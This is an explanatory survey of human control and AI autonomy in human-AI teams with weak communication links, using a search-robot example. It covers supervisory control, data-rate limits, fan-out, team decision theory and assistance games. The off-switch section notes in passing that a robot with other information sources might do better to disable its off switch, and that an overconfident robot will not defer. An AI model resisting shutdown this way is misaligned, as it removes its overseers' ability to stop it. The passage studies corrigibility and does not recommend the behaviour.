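# Human control and AI autonomy in cooperative teams with limited communication

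## The basic ideas of control, autonomy and limited communication

In a human-AI team with limited communication, people and AI agents work towards a shared goal but can exchange only a little information, or only slowly. Suppose a fire officer outside a collapsed car park is directing four search robots inside it. Concrete blocks much of the radio signal, so the link carries only short text messages and an occasional still picture, several seconds late, and it drops out whenever a robot goes behind a thick wall. The officer knows that a witness last saw a family on the second level and that the east stairs may fall. The robots' cameras and microphones pick up what the officer can't see or hear. Neither side can pass on everything it has, so someone must decide in advance which decisions must wait for the officer and which the robots can make themselves.

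*Human control*, in such a team, is the officer's power to set, change or stop what a robot does in time for it to matter. A stop command that arrives after the robot has driven onto the stairs is too late to count as control. *Autonomy* is the range of decisions a robot takes without waiting for a person. Describing a robot's autonomy means answering two questions from the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report on military teams: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? For example, a robot can be free to choose its route around a wrecked car but not to enter the stairwell.

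The *leader* sets the direction of the joint work, and the *follower* fits its actions to that direction. The officer usually leads, but a robot that picks up tapping behind a wall and calls the other three over leads for those few minutes, even though the officer can still order it away. A robot shows *deference* when it reaches a hot door and hands the decision to the officer instead of acting. Engineers have a formula for the team's *fan-out*, the number of robots the officer can direct without leaving any idle.

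### What a link can carry

The *bandwidth* of a link is how much information it carries per unit of time, and its *latency* is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. The two vary independently. A sharp video feed that arrives a minute late has high bandwidth and high latency, while an emergency-stop button on a direct wire has very little of either. The direction of the link also matters. If only the officer can transmit, the officer gets no confirmation that orders arrived. When only the robots can transmit, the officer can see a mistake happening but can't send an order to correct it.

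The fourth property is the form communication takes. Partners may have buttons, a fixed set of signals, free language, or only their own motion. A robot that slows and turns towards a doorway shows where it is going without using the radio, provided that someone can see it. *Legibility* is how quickly and correctly an observer can tell what a partner intends, and *intent inference* is working out a partner's goal from its words or actions. A statement such as "I will take the north ramp" is *cheap talk*, a message that takes no resources to send and does not commit the sender to anything, although on the car park's radio it does use some airtime.

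*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey of what machines would need to cooperate well, connects these properties to how partners work together. It begins with *common ground*, the knowledge and vocabulary that partners share and know they share. Without any common ground, partners cannot understand each other's signals. With enough of it, a short message can replace a long one. For example, a person can propose carrying a box into the lounge without telling everyone how to move their hands and feet. A narrow channel forces people to compress their messages in this way.

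Building common ground takes effort but saves effort later, so the right amount depends on how varied the later messages will be. Dafoe and colleagues compare scuba divers, who agree on a small set of hand signs with one precise meaning each, with users of American Sign Language, who accept the ambiguity of a full language because they need its range. The officer faces the same choice before the robots go in. Twenty numeric codes would fit the radio and leave little room for misreading, but none will mean "the tapping may be a loose pipe". Free language can express that, but it also leaves doubt about which stairs "the far stairs" are. Partners resolve such doubts through *grounding*, an exchange to check that they have understood a message, which requires a two-way link and at least one more message.

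Dafoe and colleagues argue that communication delay affects how much autonomy each partner needs and how much planning and prediction must go into each message. Their main example is a Mars rover, which no one on Earth can steer in real time because signals take minutes to reach it. They find the same problem between governments. During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than twelve hours, and Washington and Moscow afterwards installed a hotline.

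The argument rests on examples, and the survey offers no measure of how much autonomy a given delay calls for. The argument also needs at least one qualification, because the effect of a delay depends on how fast events unfold. An eight-second delay is harmless when a robot is parked on a ledge but far too long when it is rolling towards the edge. A team can also leave every decision to the person if the machine stops after each step and waits, though the work then takes longer. People did this in the earliest experiments on the problem.

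### From steering to supervising

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between an operator's controls and a remote mechanical arm. Most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement without feedback, stopped until its result came back, then made the next. The strategy worked, and Ferrell could predict how long a task would take from trials run without any delay. The time depended on how the task broke down into blind movements. Because the arm had no autonomy, the operators had to wait after each movement, and these waits add up quickly. If a robot needs forty such movements to cross one floor of the car park, and messages take four seconds each way, the officer spends more than five minutes waiting for pictures.

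Delay makes continuous remote steering slow and can also make it unstable. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a review of research needs for work in space, explains that when a remote arm's contact forces are fed back to the operator's hand late, they make the whole control loop unstable. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a solution in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, with a view to machines that would work on the moon and beyond at a command from Earth. In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals and intervenes occasionally while the machine runs the moment-to-moment control loop. The fast feedback about slip, contact and balance stays inside the machine, where delay is negligible. Latency still limits how quickly the person can assign and check tasks, but it no longer destabilizes the movement itself.

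Sheridan describes a supervisor who sends a machine goals, constraints, plans and contingencies. The machine reports its progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data only when the supervisor asks for it, so the arrangement suits a low-bandwidth link. Sheridan notes that it helps even when there is no delay, since a machine can catch a slipping object faster than a distant person can react. He also notes that one person can supervise several machines.

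*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) then gave the field its best-known scale, which has ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves; at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto; at level 7 the computer acts and then reports; at level 10 it acts without consulting or informing the person. The scale does not include the communication link, which can change a system's level in practice even when the design stays the same. Suppose a robot announces that it will force a door in ten seconds unless the officer objects, and messages take six seconds each way. The earliest possible objection arrives two seconds after the robot has forced the door, so a robot designed for level 6 is in practice operating at level 7.

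Fixed levels also require somebody to choose one beforehand. Mixed-initiative systems, in which either partner may take the next step, let the choice vary from moment to moment. Horvitz applied this idea in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's e-mail program described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut scanned each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. Depending on this estimate, it waited, asked the user, or filled in the calendar itself. The user could start or dismiss it at any point.

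The choice between acting and waiting depends on expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service, *b* the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and *c* the harm of acting when the user does not. Acting is better than waiting when *pb* is larger than (1 − *p*)*c*, or when *p* is larger than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If an unwanted action does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should be at least 80% sure before acting. LookOut asked the user when its confidence was in the middle range. A question in an office distracts the user for a moment, but a question sent over the officer's radio leaves a robot idle until the reply arrives, so a slower link leaves fewer cases in which asking is better than both acting and waiting.

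In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues, who study people's work with complex technology, published ten challenges for making automation a team player. An agent should enter a basic compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together and to give notice before dropping out. It should have adequate models of its partners, be predictable and directable, reveal its status and intentions, and interpret its partners' signals. It should also be able to negotiate goals, plan with them, help manage the team's attention, and limit the effort spent on coordination.

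Directability means that people can assess and change what an agent does as conditions change. Klein and his colleagues favoured doing this through policies, which are explicit bounds on the agent's behaviour that people can alter while it runs. A policy suits a poor radio link because the officer sends it once and it governs many later decisions. The case for revealing intentions came from airliners, where flight-management computers had left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation could also compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it neared the limit of its authority, and the crew then took over late and unprepared. Goal negotiation mattered because the planning software of the time turned a set of goals into a complete plan, with no way to renegotiate them when the situation changed.

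Nearly all of this requires messages. At an army exercise, the same researchers saw a brigade commander telephone a staff officer just to check that he had noticed a change on their shared display. This call was an example of grounding, and it took up the commander's time. Klein and his colleagues recognized the effort that coordination takes in their tenth challenge, but they gave no rule for weighing it against the other nine, even though this weighing is most of the problem when the communication link is weak.

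Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the idea that computers are teammates and wants designers to build devices that people operate. The National Academies committee answers that the team metaphor directs attention to coordination, which matters more as machines become more capable, and that team members need not have equal authority. Both sides keep a person in charge, so they disagree less than it seems about who should decide what. The disagreement does affect what designers plan for, because someone who thinks of the robot as an appliance may never consider how it should signal doubt.

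### Why more autonomy need not mean less control

The ten levels form a single scale, and many readers concluded from it that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman, who had repeated the scale in his textbook, now rejects that reading and uses two axes, one for automation and one for human control. A camera can be high on both because it sets focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot and when. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a chapter on the field's foundations, keeps his two axes and calls the failures at the corners of the graph "over-automation" and "over-control".

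The same is true of the search robots. An officer who chooses the floor, forbids the stairs and can call a robot back loses no control when it picks its own way through rubble. This autonomy may even increase the officer's control, because a radio link that doesn't carry steering commands has more room for important orders.

The two axes are not always independent, though. Shneiderman sets aside a region for airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which act too fast for anyone to intervene. People do their work earlier, in design and testing, and later, in monitoring. Latency adds more cases to this region. With a delay of six seconds each way, the officer cannot intervene in any hazard that runs its course in under twelve seconds, and can handle it only through a rule set in advance.

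A good communication link does not guarantee control either. In Shneiderman's account of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were on board the aircraft but lacked common ground with its automatic control system, because the makers had left the system out of the manual and had not trained crews to override it.

The National Academies committee adopts a NATO working group's list of five things a person needs for meaningful control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Delay reduces the time available, and low bandwidth limits the person's understanding of the situation. Prediction is the one a team can improve before the mission starts, by training together and agreeing on rules.

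Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, point out that "meaningful human control" still has no agreed definition. In theirs, people set the goals and keep the power to reject or change what the AI produces. The AI has full autonomy for routine work, people supervise its proposals at moderate risk, and people make the decision when the risk is high. This is sensible in a hospital where a doctor is nearby, but it does not settle what a robot should do when it faces a high-risk choice out of radio contact and can only wait or act on a standing order.

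### Where the evidence lies

Research on these questions falls into five kinds. Mathematical theory proves limits that hold as long as its assumptions about the task and the communication link are true. Simulations don't involve people, so researchers can change the penalty for sending a message or the capacity of a channel and rerun the work thousands of times. Controlled experiments with people can isolate a cause, but usually in a short game. Field trials use real radios in outdoor conditions, but they have few runs and many things change at once. Usage records from software agents cover large numbers of people doing their own work, but they rarely show what would have happened under a different arrangement.

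*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers, containing 54 studies, presented as research on human-AI teaming. In 34 of the studies, one person worked with one AI. No study combined several people with several AIs, and only three gave one person more than two AI partners, whereas the officer has four. People managed others in 20 studies and advised in 4, while AIs managed in 2 and advised in 32. Five types of team accounted for 42 of the studies.

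| Type of team in Hughes and Habli | Studies | Members | How the work passes between them | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | 2 | In sequence, typically AI advice and then a human decision | One member |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | 3 or more | All together, in different roles | Shared |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | 2 | Back and forth, in different roles | One member |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | 2 | Back and forth, in the same role | Shared |
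| Group equanimity | 3 | 3 or more | All together, in the same role | Shared |

Hughes and Habli warn against carrying a result from one type to another. A finding about shared leadership between two players in *Rocket League*, a football game played with cars, is weak evidence about a person who accepts or rejects an AI's label for a photograph. They found no negotiation, partly because they define it as something that happens between parties in conflict and count joint planning towards a common goal as problem-solving.

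The review has gaps that matter especially for teams with limited communication. Its search stopped at April 2025 and required the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it could have missed papers on "human-autonomy" or "human-agent" teams. The reviewers classified 43 of the 54 studies as having the person and the AI in the same place, but they had to stretch that category to include shared simulated environments. They recorded who communicates with whom, but neither their coding scheme nor the reporting checklist they propose for future studies includes bandwidth or latency. Readers therefore cannot determine from the review how many of the 54 teams had to work through a low-bandwidth or delayed channel.

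## Theory of how much control a narrow channel can carry

Hughes and Habli's review left out bandwidth and latency, but theorists have studied both for decades. Most of their results are limits that a team must stay within to succeed, though doing so does not guarantee success.

### The data-rate theorem

Suppose one of the officer's search robots balances on two wheels. If it tilts a little and nothing corrects it, the tilt doubles every second. The robot's motors can push it upright, but a remote controller has to send them commands over a radio link. The *data-rate theorem* of networked control gives the lowest bandwidth at which the controller can keep the robot upright. Nair and Evans proved versions of it in the early 2000s, as did Tatikonda and Mitter.

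*Control Capacity* (2017) models a single variable with an equation in which the next error equals *a* times the present error, plus a correction and a random disturbance. The controller can keep the error within bounds only if the link carries more than log₂|*a*| bits per step, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If a robot's tilt doubles each second, *a* is 2 and the link must carry more than 1 bit per second. Ten such robots need more than 10 bits per second in total, because each tilts independently and needs its own corrections. A robot on four wheels needs none, since its small tilts die away on their own.

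The proof is a counting argument. If the controller knows only that the tilt lies within a one-degree range, a second later that range has grown to two degrees. One bit is enough to identify which half contains the tilt, which brings the uncertainty back to one degree. Below one bit per second, the range keeps widening, and choosing corrections more skillfully does not help because the controller no longer knows which way to push. In general, a message of *R* bits divides the range into 2^*R* parts while growth multiplies it by |*a*|, so the uncertainty shrinks only if 2^*R* is larger than |*a*|.

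*Control Capacity* illustrates the same argument by writing the error as a binary number with its digits stacked vertically, the largest at the top. At every step, growth shifts the stack up by log₂|*a*| places, and disturbances add new, unknown digits at the bottom. The controller must cancel log₂|*a*| digits per step, and it can't cancel a digit whose value it doesn't know.

Disturbances are also why the rate must exceed the minimum. If bumps in the floor add uncertainty of width *w* at each step, the uncertainty left after each message settles at *w*/(2^*R* − |*a*|). For the balancing robot, 2 bits per second hold it to half of *w*, and 3 bits hold it to a sixth. At exactly 1 bit, the denominator is zero and the uncertainty grows without limit. Practical schemes usually need a margin too. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) handles unknown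 disturbances using a condition stricter than the theoretical minimum, although engineers can make the gap as small as they like by fitting the code to the machine.

Noise on the link makes control harder. Engineers normally rate a noisy channel by its Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which messages can get through almost without error. Reaching that rate can require long blocks of code, and the tilt keeps growing while the receiver waits for a block to finish. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, show that Shannon capacity is therefore not enough to tell whether a link can stabilize a machine. They replace it with "anytime capacity", which includes a requirement on how reliable the messages are.

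Latency is a separate problem. A fixed delay leaves the minimum data rate unchanged, but every disturbance grows until the correction arrives. If a robot starts one centimetre off course, its error doubles every second, and messages take six seconds each way, the error reaches about 41 metres before the first correction takes effect. The error may still be mathematically bounded, but it is large enough for the robot to hit a wall long before the correction arrives.

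### What a person can send

Published estimates of how fast people produce information differ by a factor of about four. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupe, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speech carries about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages studied. Speakers talk faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research centre, a syllable carries between 5 bits (a choice among 32 possible syllables) and 8 bits (a choice among 256). At 39 bits per second, a speaker would produce roughly eight 5-bit syllables or five 8-bit syllables each second.

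*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English carries about one bit per character because much of it is predictable, so this typist produces about 10 bits per second. Professional players of StarCraft, a game in which each player commands an army, also produce about 10, and people in laboratory tests of choice and reaction produce about 5.

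The two headline figures conflict less than they seem to. Zheng and Meister's table includes both the 39 bits per second and a figure of about 13 bits per second for English narration at 160 words a minute. Much of the difference probably comes from how each method handles predictability, since the 13-bit figure assumes one bit per character, which already leaves out nearly everything a reader could guess from context.

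*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure measures only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. It includes which key someone presses but not how hard they press it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but that the estimate also leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover after tripping. Including those signals, he said, would give a vastly higher rate.

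Ten balancing robots need more than 10 bits per second. One person could easily supply that by the speech estimate, but would fall just short by the behaviour estimate. An average typist would fall well short. The New York Times reports a mean of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, which is about 4 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's arithmetic.

This comparison is only a rough bound and could be wrong in either direction. The theorem applies to bits about the robots' errors that arrive on time in a code the robots can use, whereas most of what a speaker says is about something else. Corrections to ten robots are also much less predictable than English prose, and expert typists slow down sharply when typing random characters. The person must also watch and react to ten tilts. However, a practised operator with a good joystick may draw on some of the unconscious skill that Sauerbrei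 had in mind.

The case is clearer for faster errors. If each robot's tilt doubles ten times a second, ten robots need more than 100 bits per second, which exceeds both estimates, so the robots must correct their own tilts. Sending goals takes far less capacity. Suppose the officer sends each of ten robots to one of 16 rooms once a minute. Each order takes 4 bits, so all ten robots need two-thirds of a bit per second, which even a poor radio can carry.

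These figures support Ferrell and Sheridan's case for supervisory control. The theorem doesn't determine which of the slow choices the person should keep, because the robot may be better at making a choice even if that choice takes few bits to send.

### How many agents one person can direct

Once the robots balance and steer themselves, the officer will probably run out of time before the link runs out of capacity. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a simple robot that drives on a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its *neglect time* is how long it stays above an acceptable level of effectiveness after a person last attended to it. Its *interaction time*, which Olsen and Goodrich call interaction effort, is how long the person needs to get it working again, including working out what has happened.

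Suppose each robot works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the officer's attention. While the first robot works, the officer has time for six others, making seven in all. Fan-out is therefore neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. If each exchange takes 40 seconds instead, the officer has time for only three others, and fan-out falls to four.

A delayed link can cause this fall. If a 20-second exchange includes two questions from the officer, and messages take five seconds each way, waiting for the answers adds 20 seconds. The robots would then have to work alone for 240 seconds, twice as long as before, to bring fan-out back to seven. In this formula, autonomy and link quality can substitute for each other because fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times. Olsen and Goodrich note that latency resembles neglect, so methods developed for delayed links,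 such as sending a robot a list of waypoints, also help a person who is busy with other robots.

A longer neglect time is not always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can increase it just by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robot that reasons from instructions in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person has less free time than before.

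Interaction time is hard to measure because an observer can't see when a person is thinking about a particular robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure how long robots stay active and how many a person keeps going, then use the equation to calculate the interaction effort.

The formula assumes that robots ask for help in turn, at regular intervals. In the example with seven robots, each robot needs attention just as the previous exchange ends, so the officer is always busy. Real robots get stuck at irregular times. In the standard queueing model for one mechanic who looks after several machines, both running times and repair times vary at random. With seven robots and the same averages of 120 and 20 seconds, an average of about 1.3 robots are waiting at any moment in that model. The officer is idle for almost a fifth of the time, yet the average wait is about 32 seconds, which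 is longer than the exchange itself and might be too long for a robot on the unstable east stairs.

Switching between robots takes time too. If the officer needs 10 seconds to recall where a robot is and what it was doing, each exchange takes 30 seconds and fan-out drops from seven to five. Later versions of the formula include both waiting and switching time. Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction effort to rise with the number of robots, because working memory is limited. The task can also limit how many robots are useful. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot adds nothing, and robots that all start in one corner get in each other's way.

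Fan-out also depends on trust. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can. An officer who checks a robot after 60 seconds, although it could have run for 120, gets a fan-out of four instead of seven. In their study, this model predicted people's actual fan-out better than the two most common models, which both overestimated it. A poor link could plausibly widen the gap between the two times, because the officer sees less of what the robot can do.

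Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use neglect tolerance to find fan-out, the largest team a person can manage, assuming that the robots work independently. Robots in a swarm do not work independently, and a swarm can even benefit from being left alone. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* describes tasks in which a person wants to redirect a moving swarm from one goal to another. The swarm sometimes reaches the new goal sooner if the person waits before sending the order. Fan-out is best used as an optimistic upper limit for robots that work on separate jobs.

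### When a message is worth sending

Fan-out treats every exchange as equally useful, but decision theory can be used to estimate what a particular message is worth. The usual model, a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, describes a team whose members share one measure of success but each see only part of the situation. Each member follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has observed so far. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) uses the example of two robots on a grid that cannot see each other and must meet as soon as possible. The robots can plan together freely beforehand, but once they set off, sending a message may use bandwidth or computing time, or reveal information to a competitor who is listening.

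A sender should transmit when the team can expect to gain more from the message than it loses by sending it. Tambe's STEAM, a program for coordinating teams of agents, applied a simple version of this rule to an agent that learns the team has reached its goal. The agent multiplies the probability that its teammates don't know by the loss if they carry on needlessly, and announces the news if the result is greater than the loss from sending the message. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, derived a more exact test, which compares all the possible outcomes of sending with all those of staying silent. They found that STEAM tends to send too many messages across a significant range of problems.

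Suppose a robot has to carry oxygen to the second level. The south ramp takes 6 minutes. The north ramp takes 4 minutes if it is clear, but the robot estimates a 30% chance that rubble is blocking it, and turning back would make the trip 12 minutes. Going north therefore takes 6.4 minutes on average (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12), so without a radio message from the officer, the robot goes south.

Now suppose the officer can see the north ramp from the street. If the ramp is blocked, telling the robot gains nothing, because the robot is going south anyway. If the ramp is clear, the message saves 2 minutes and is worth sending whenever it takes the team less time than that. The officer needs only one message, "north is clear", and the robot can take silence to mean the ramp is blocked.

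Latency reduces the benefit of the message. If the robot has to stop at the fork until a message would have arrived, it waits whether the ramp is clear or not. Its average journey falls to 4.6 minutes plus the wait, so waiting saves time only if it lasts less than 1.4 minutes (84 seconds). If the delay is longer, the robot should set off south without asking.

This calculation is easy because there is one fork and one possible message. In a long mission, each message changes the value of later ones, and the best plan becomes very hard to compute. Pynadath and Tambe classify the difficulty by what the team can observe and the penalty for sending messages.

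| What the team can observe | No messages, or messages that may have a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each member sees the whole situation | P | P |
| The members' observations together reveal the situation | NEXP | P |
| Even together, their observations leave doubt | NEXP | PSPACE |
| No member gets any feedback | NP | NP |

All the entries are for the hardest problems in each class. Problems in P can be solved in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, which is impossible for the NEXP entries. PSPACE is the difficulty of planning for a single agent that can't see everything. NP covers problems whose solutions are easy to check, though nobody knows a fast general way to find them.

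The second and third rows show how the link affects the difficulty of planning. When messages carry no penalty, sharing every observation is at least as good as any other strategy, and the team can then plan as though it were a single agent. With any penalty, planning can be as hard as it is without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein, who also allowed for a penalty on messages, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. Planning is easier when the robots' tasks are more separate. Goldman and Zilberstein found polynomial-time methods for some cases where each robot's movements and observations don't affect the others'.

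These are worst cases for finding the best possible plan, not measures of how well a team performs. Pynadath and Tambe note that switching off every sensor makes planning easier but the results worse. Even their test for a single announcement can be too slow to use. With 10 possible situations, 3 possible sets of observations and 10 steps left, the calculation can involve about 590 trillion combinations. Designers therefore use shortcuts. *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2003) uses a myopic shortcut, which weighs the immediate benefit of communicating without calculating all the later effects. Other researchers let simulated agents learn how to spend a limited message budget.

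### Knowing what to say

Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and correctly, that team members remember everything, and that they all share the same model of the task and know that they do. Reading silence as "north is blocked" depends on the first assumption. If the radio loses the officer's message, the robot takes the longer route and neither partner learns why.

The shared model matters even more. Suppose the officer sees correctly whether the ramp is blocked but wrongly believes that the robot will go north unless warned. The officer then sends a warning when the ramp is blocked, which makes no difference, and stays silent when it is clear, which wastes 2 minutes.

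People often don't even know that a message is needed. The officer may know that the north ramp is clear without knowing that a robot is standing at the fork. The robot knows that the state of the ramp matters but can't see it. Neither can work out the value of the message alone. This problem doesn't arise in the models, where both partners have the same description of the task and a fixed list of possible messages. One remedy is for the robot to ask, and researchers have used game models to study when it should. But the robot can only ask about possibilities it has considered, so it won't ask about the stairs if it has never considered that they might fall.

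The other two theories also don't cover whether the robot was given the right goal. The data-rate theorem gives the number of bits needed to keep a system near a known target, such as keeping a robot upright. Under the fan-out formula, a 20-second exchange is complete as soon as the robot is moving effectively again. An officer can therefore satisfy both while quickly and clearly sending a robot to the wrong floor.

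## Game models of leading, following and asking

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can model some things that the bandwidth and fan-out formulas leave out, such as how partners settle on one plan, how an agent learns what a person wants, and when the agent should ask.

### Who moves first

A firefighter and a robot have to lift a slab together. Each can approach it from the east or the west, but they can't talk. The team scores 10 if both go east, 8 if both go west and 0 if they split up. Once both are on the same side, neither gains by switching alone, so each matching outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*. The robot does better going west whenever the chance that the firefighter goes west is above 10/18, or about 56%. Two partners with the same goal can end up on the worse side, or on different sides, because each made a reasonable guess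 about the other.

The difficulty disappears if the firefighter moves first and the robot sees the move. The robot's best reply is to match, so the firefighter compares 10 with 8 and goes east. This is the leader-follower or *Stackelberg* solution, named after an economist who studied markets where one firm sets its output before its rival. The leader picks the action with the best result, given how the follower will respond. One bit of information is enough here, but the robot must receive it before committing to an action, or the partners will have to guess again.

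Moving first matters more when the partners' scores differ. Suppose the robot's designers penalize long drives, so that the robot scores 6 for east and 9 for west, while the firefighter's scores stay at 10 and 8. Both go east if the firefighter leads, but both go west if the robot leads, because the firefighter still does better by following than by going east alone. A machine can therefore set the direction without anyone giving it authority, and a slow link makes this more likely because the partner on the spot usually moves first. The solution also assumes that the follower always gives the best reply. In the bounded-memory model used in later experiments, people adapt only to recent moves, and not always.

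### Learning the goal from what a person does

Both partners know the scores in the slab game, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a team in which only the human does. In this *assistance game*, the human and the robot receive the same reward, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it observes the human's actions. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches the robot the goal.

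In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. Because the robot infers the human's preferences from their actions in such a game, the most efficient action for a human working alone may mislead it.

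The human's three options serve as three possible messages to the robot. If every θ is equally likely, *n* messages can divide the range into *n* equal parts, so each additional bit halves the robot's remaining uncertainty. More messages can keep reducing uncertainty long after they stop improving the result. Without any message, the robot should make 50 of each, worth 50. One bit indicating whether θ is above or below a half raises the average to 67.5. A third message for values near the middle raises it to 67.8, and a fourth adds nothing because the robot has only three options. How the messages divide the range also matters, since three equal parts yield only 66.7, less than the single bit. Limiting communication does harm when it hides a difference that should change what the robot does.

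Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, but real goals are far more varied. Telling ten goals apart takes about 3.3 bits. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the method to about 10^400 possible goals. If all were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,300 bits, or more than two minutes at Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second for human behaviour. The practical figure is probably much lower, because goals have structure that a robot can exploit.

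How the robot interprets an action also affects what it learns. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape and places a block at the side.

A literal-minded robot assumes that people build as if they were alone, so it expects someone who wants the second shape to start at the side half the time. If the human wants the first shape and starts at the side, a robot that initially gave that shape a 25% chance now gives it 40%, puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, nothing the human can do in that turn, including starting on top, prevents the mistake.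 A robot that treats the move as a deliberate signal reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have started on top, so it identifies the first shape at once. This improvement takes no extra bandwidth because the human's action is the same in both cases, but it requires a person who chooses actions as signals.

The partners may not share a convention for communicating. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) considers people who know which object they want but not how the robot interprets their joystick movements. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for two partners without a common language to learn to communicate by observing each other's actions.

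### The off-switch game

After watching a person, a robot may still be unsure what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a robot should let a person stop it. The robot can carry out a planned action, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off scores 0.

A search robot could force a jammed door. Forcing it gains 10 points if the officer would want that and loses 10 if not, perhaps because the door is holding back smoke. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the officer would want the door forced, so acting immediately scores 2 on average. Waiting for the officer's decision scores 6 on average if the officer always judges correctly, because the robot then forces the door only when it should.

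| Robot's confidence | Officer's error rate | Average if it acts | Average if it asks | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 60% | 10% | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 60% | 45% | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 95% | 0% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 | −0.5 |

With these equal stakes and a robot that leans towards acting, asking helps only when the officer would be wrong less often than the robot. Any points lost by asking reduce the gain. If each second of waiting loses the team 0.2 points, the wait cancels the gain after 15 seconds for the robot in the second row, and after only 2.5 seconds for the one in the fourth.

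Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting is never worse than the other options when the human always judges correctly, and it is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. When the human can make mistakes and the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the robot's incentive to wait is σ²*S* − |μ|*C*. *S* measures how strongly the human's decisions respond to the action's real value, and *C* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty. It is weaker when the human's decisions have little to do with the action's value, so a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

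A robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, so designers can't solve the problem by making it doubt everything. The result also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, Milli and colleagues found that a robot acting on an imperfect person's inferred preferences can outperform one that follows that person's instructions literally. Deference in these models is therefore conditional, and a robot that is badly overconfident in its estimate will not defer.

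### Which way the information flows

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, which is unlikely if they communicate over a weak radio link. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that may delete some files. Only the person knows which operating system version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

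| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
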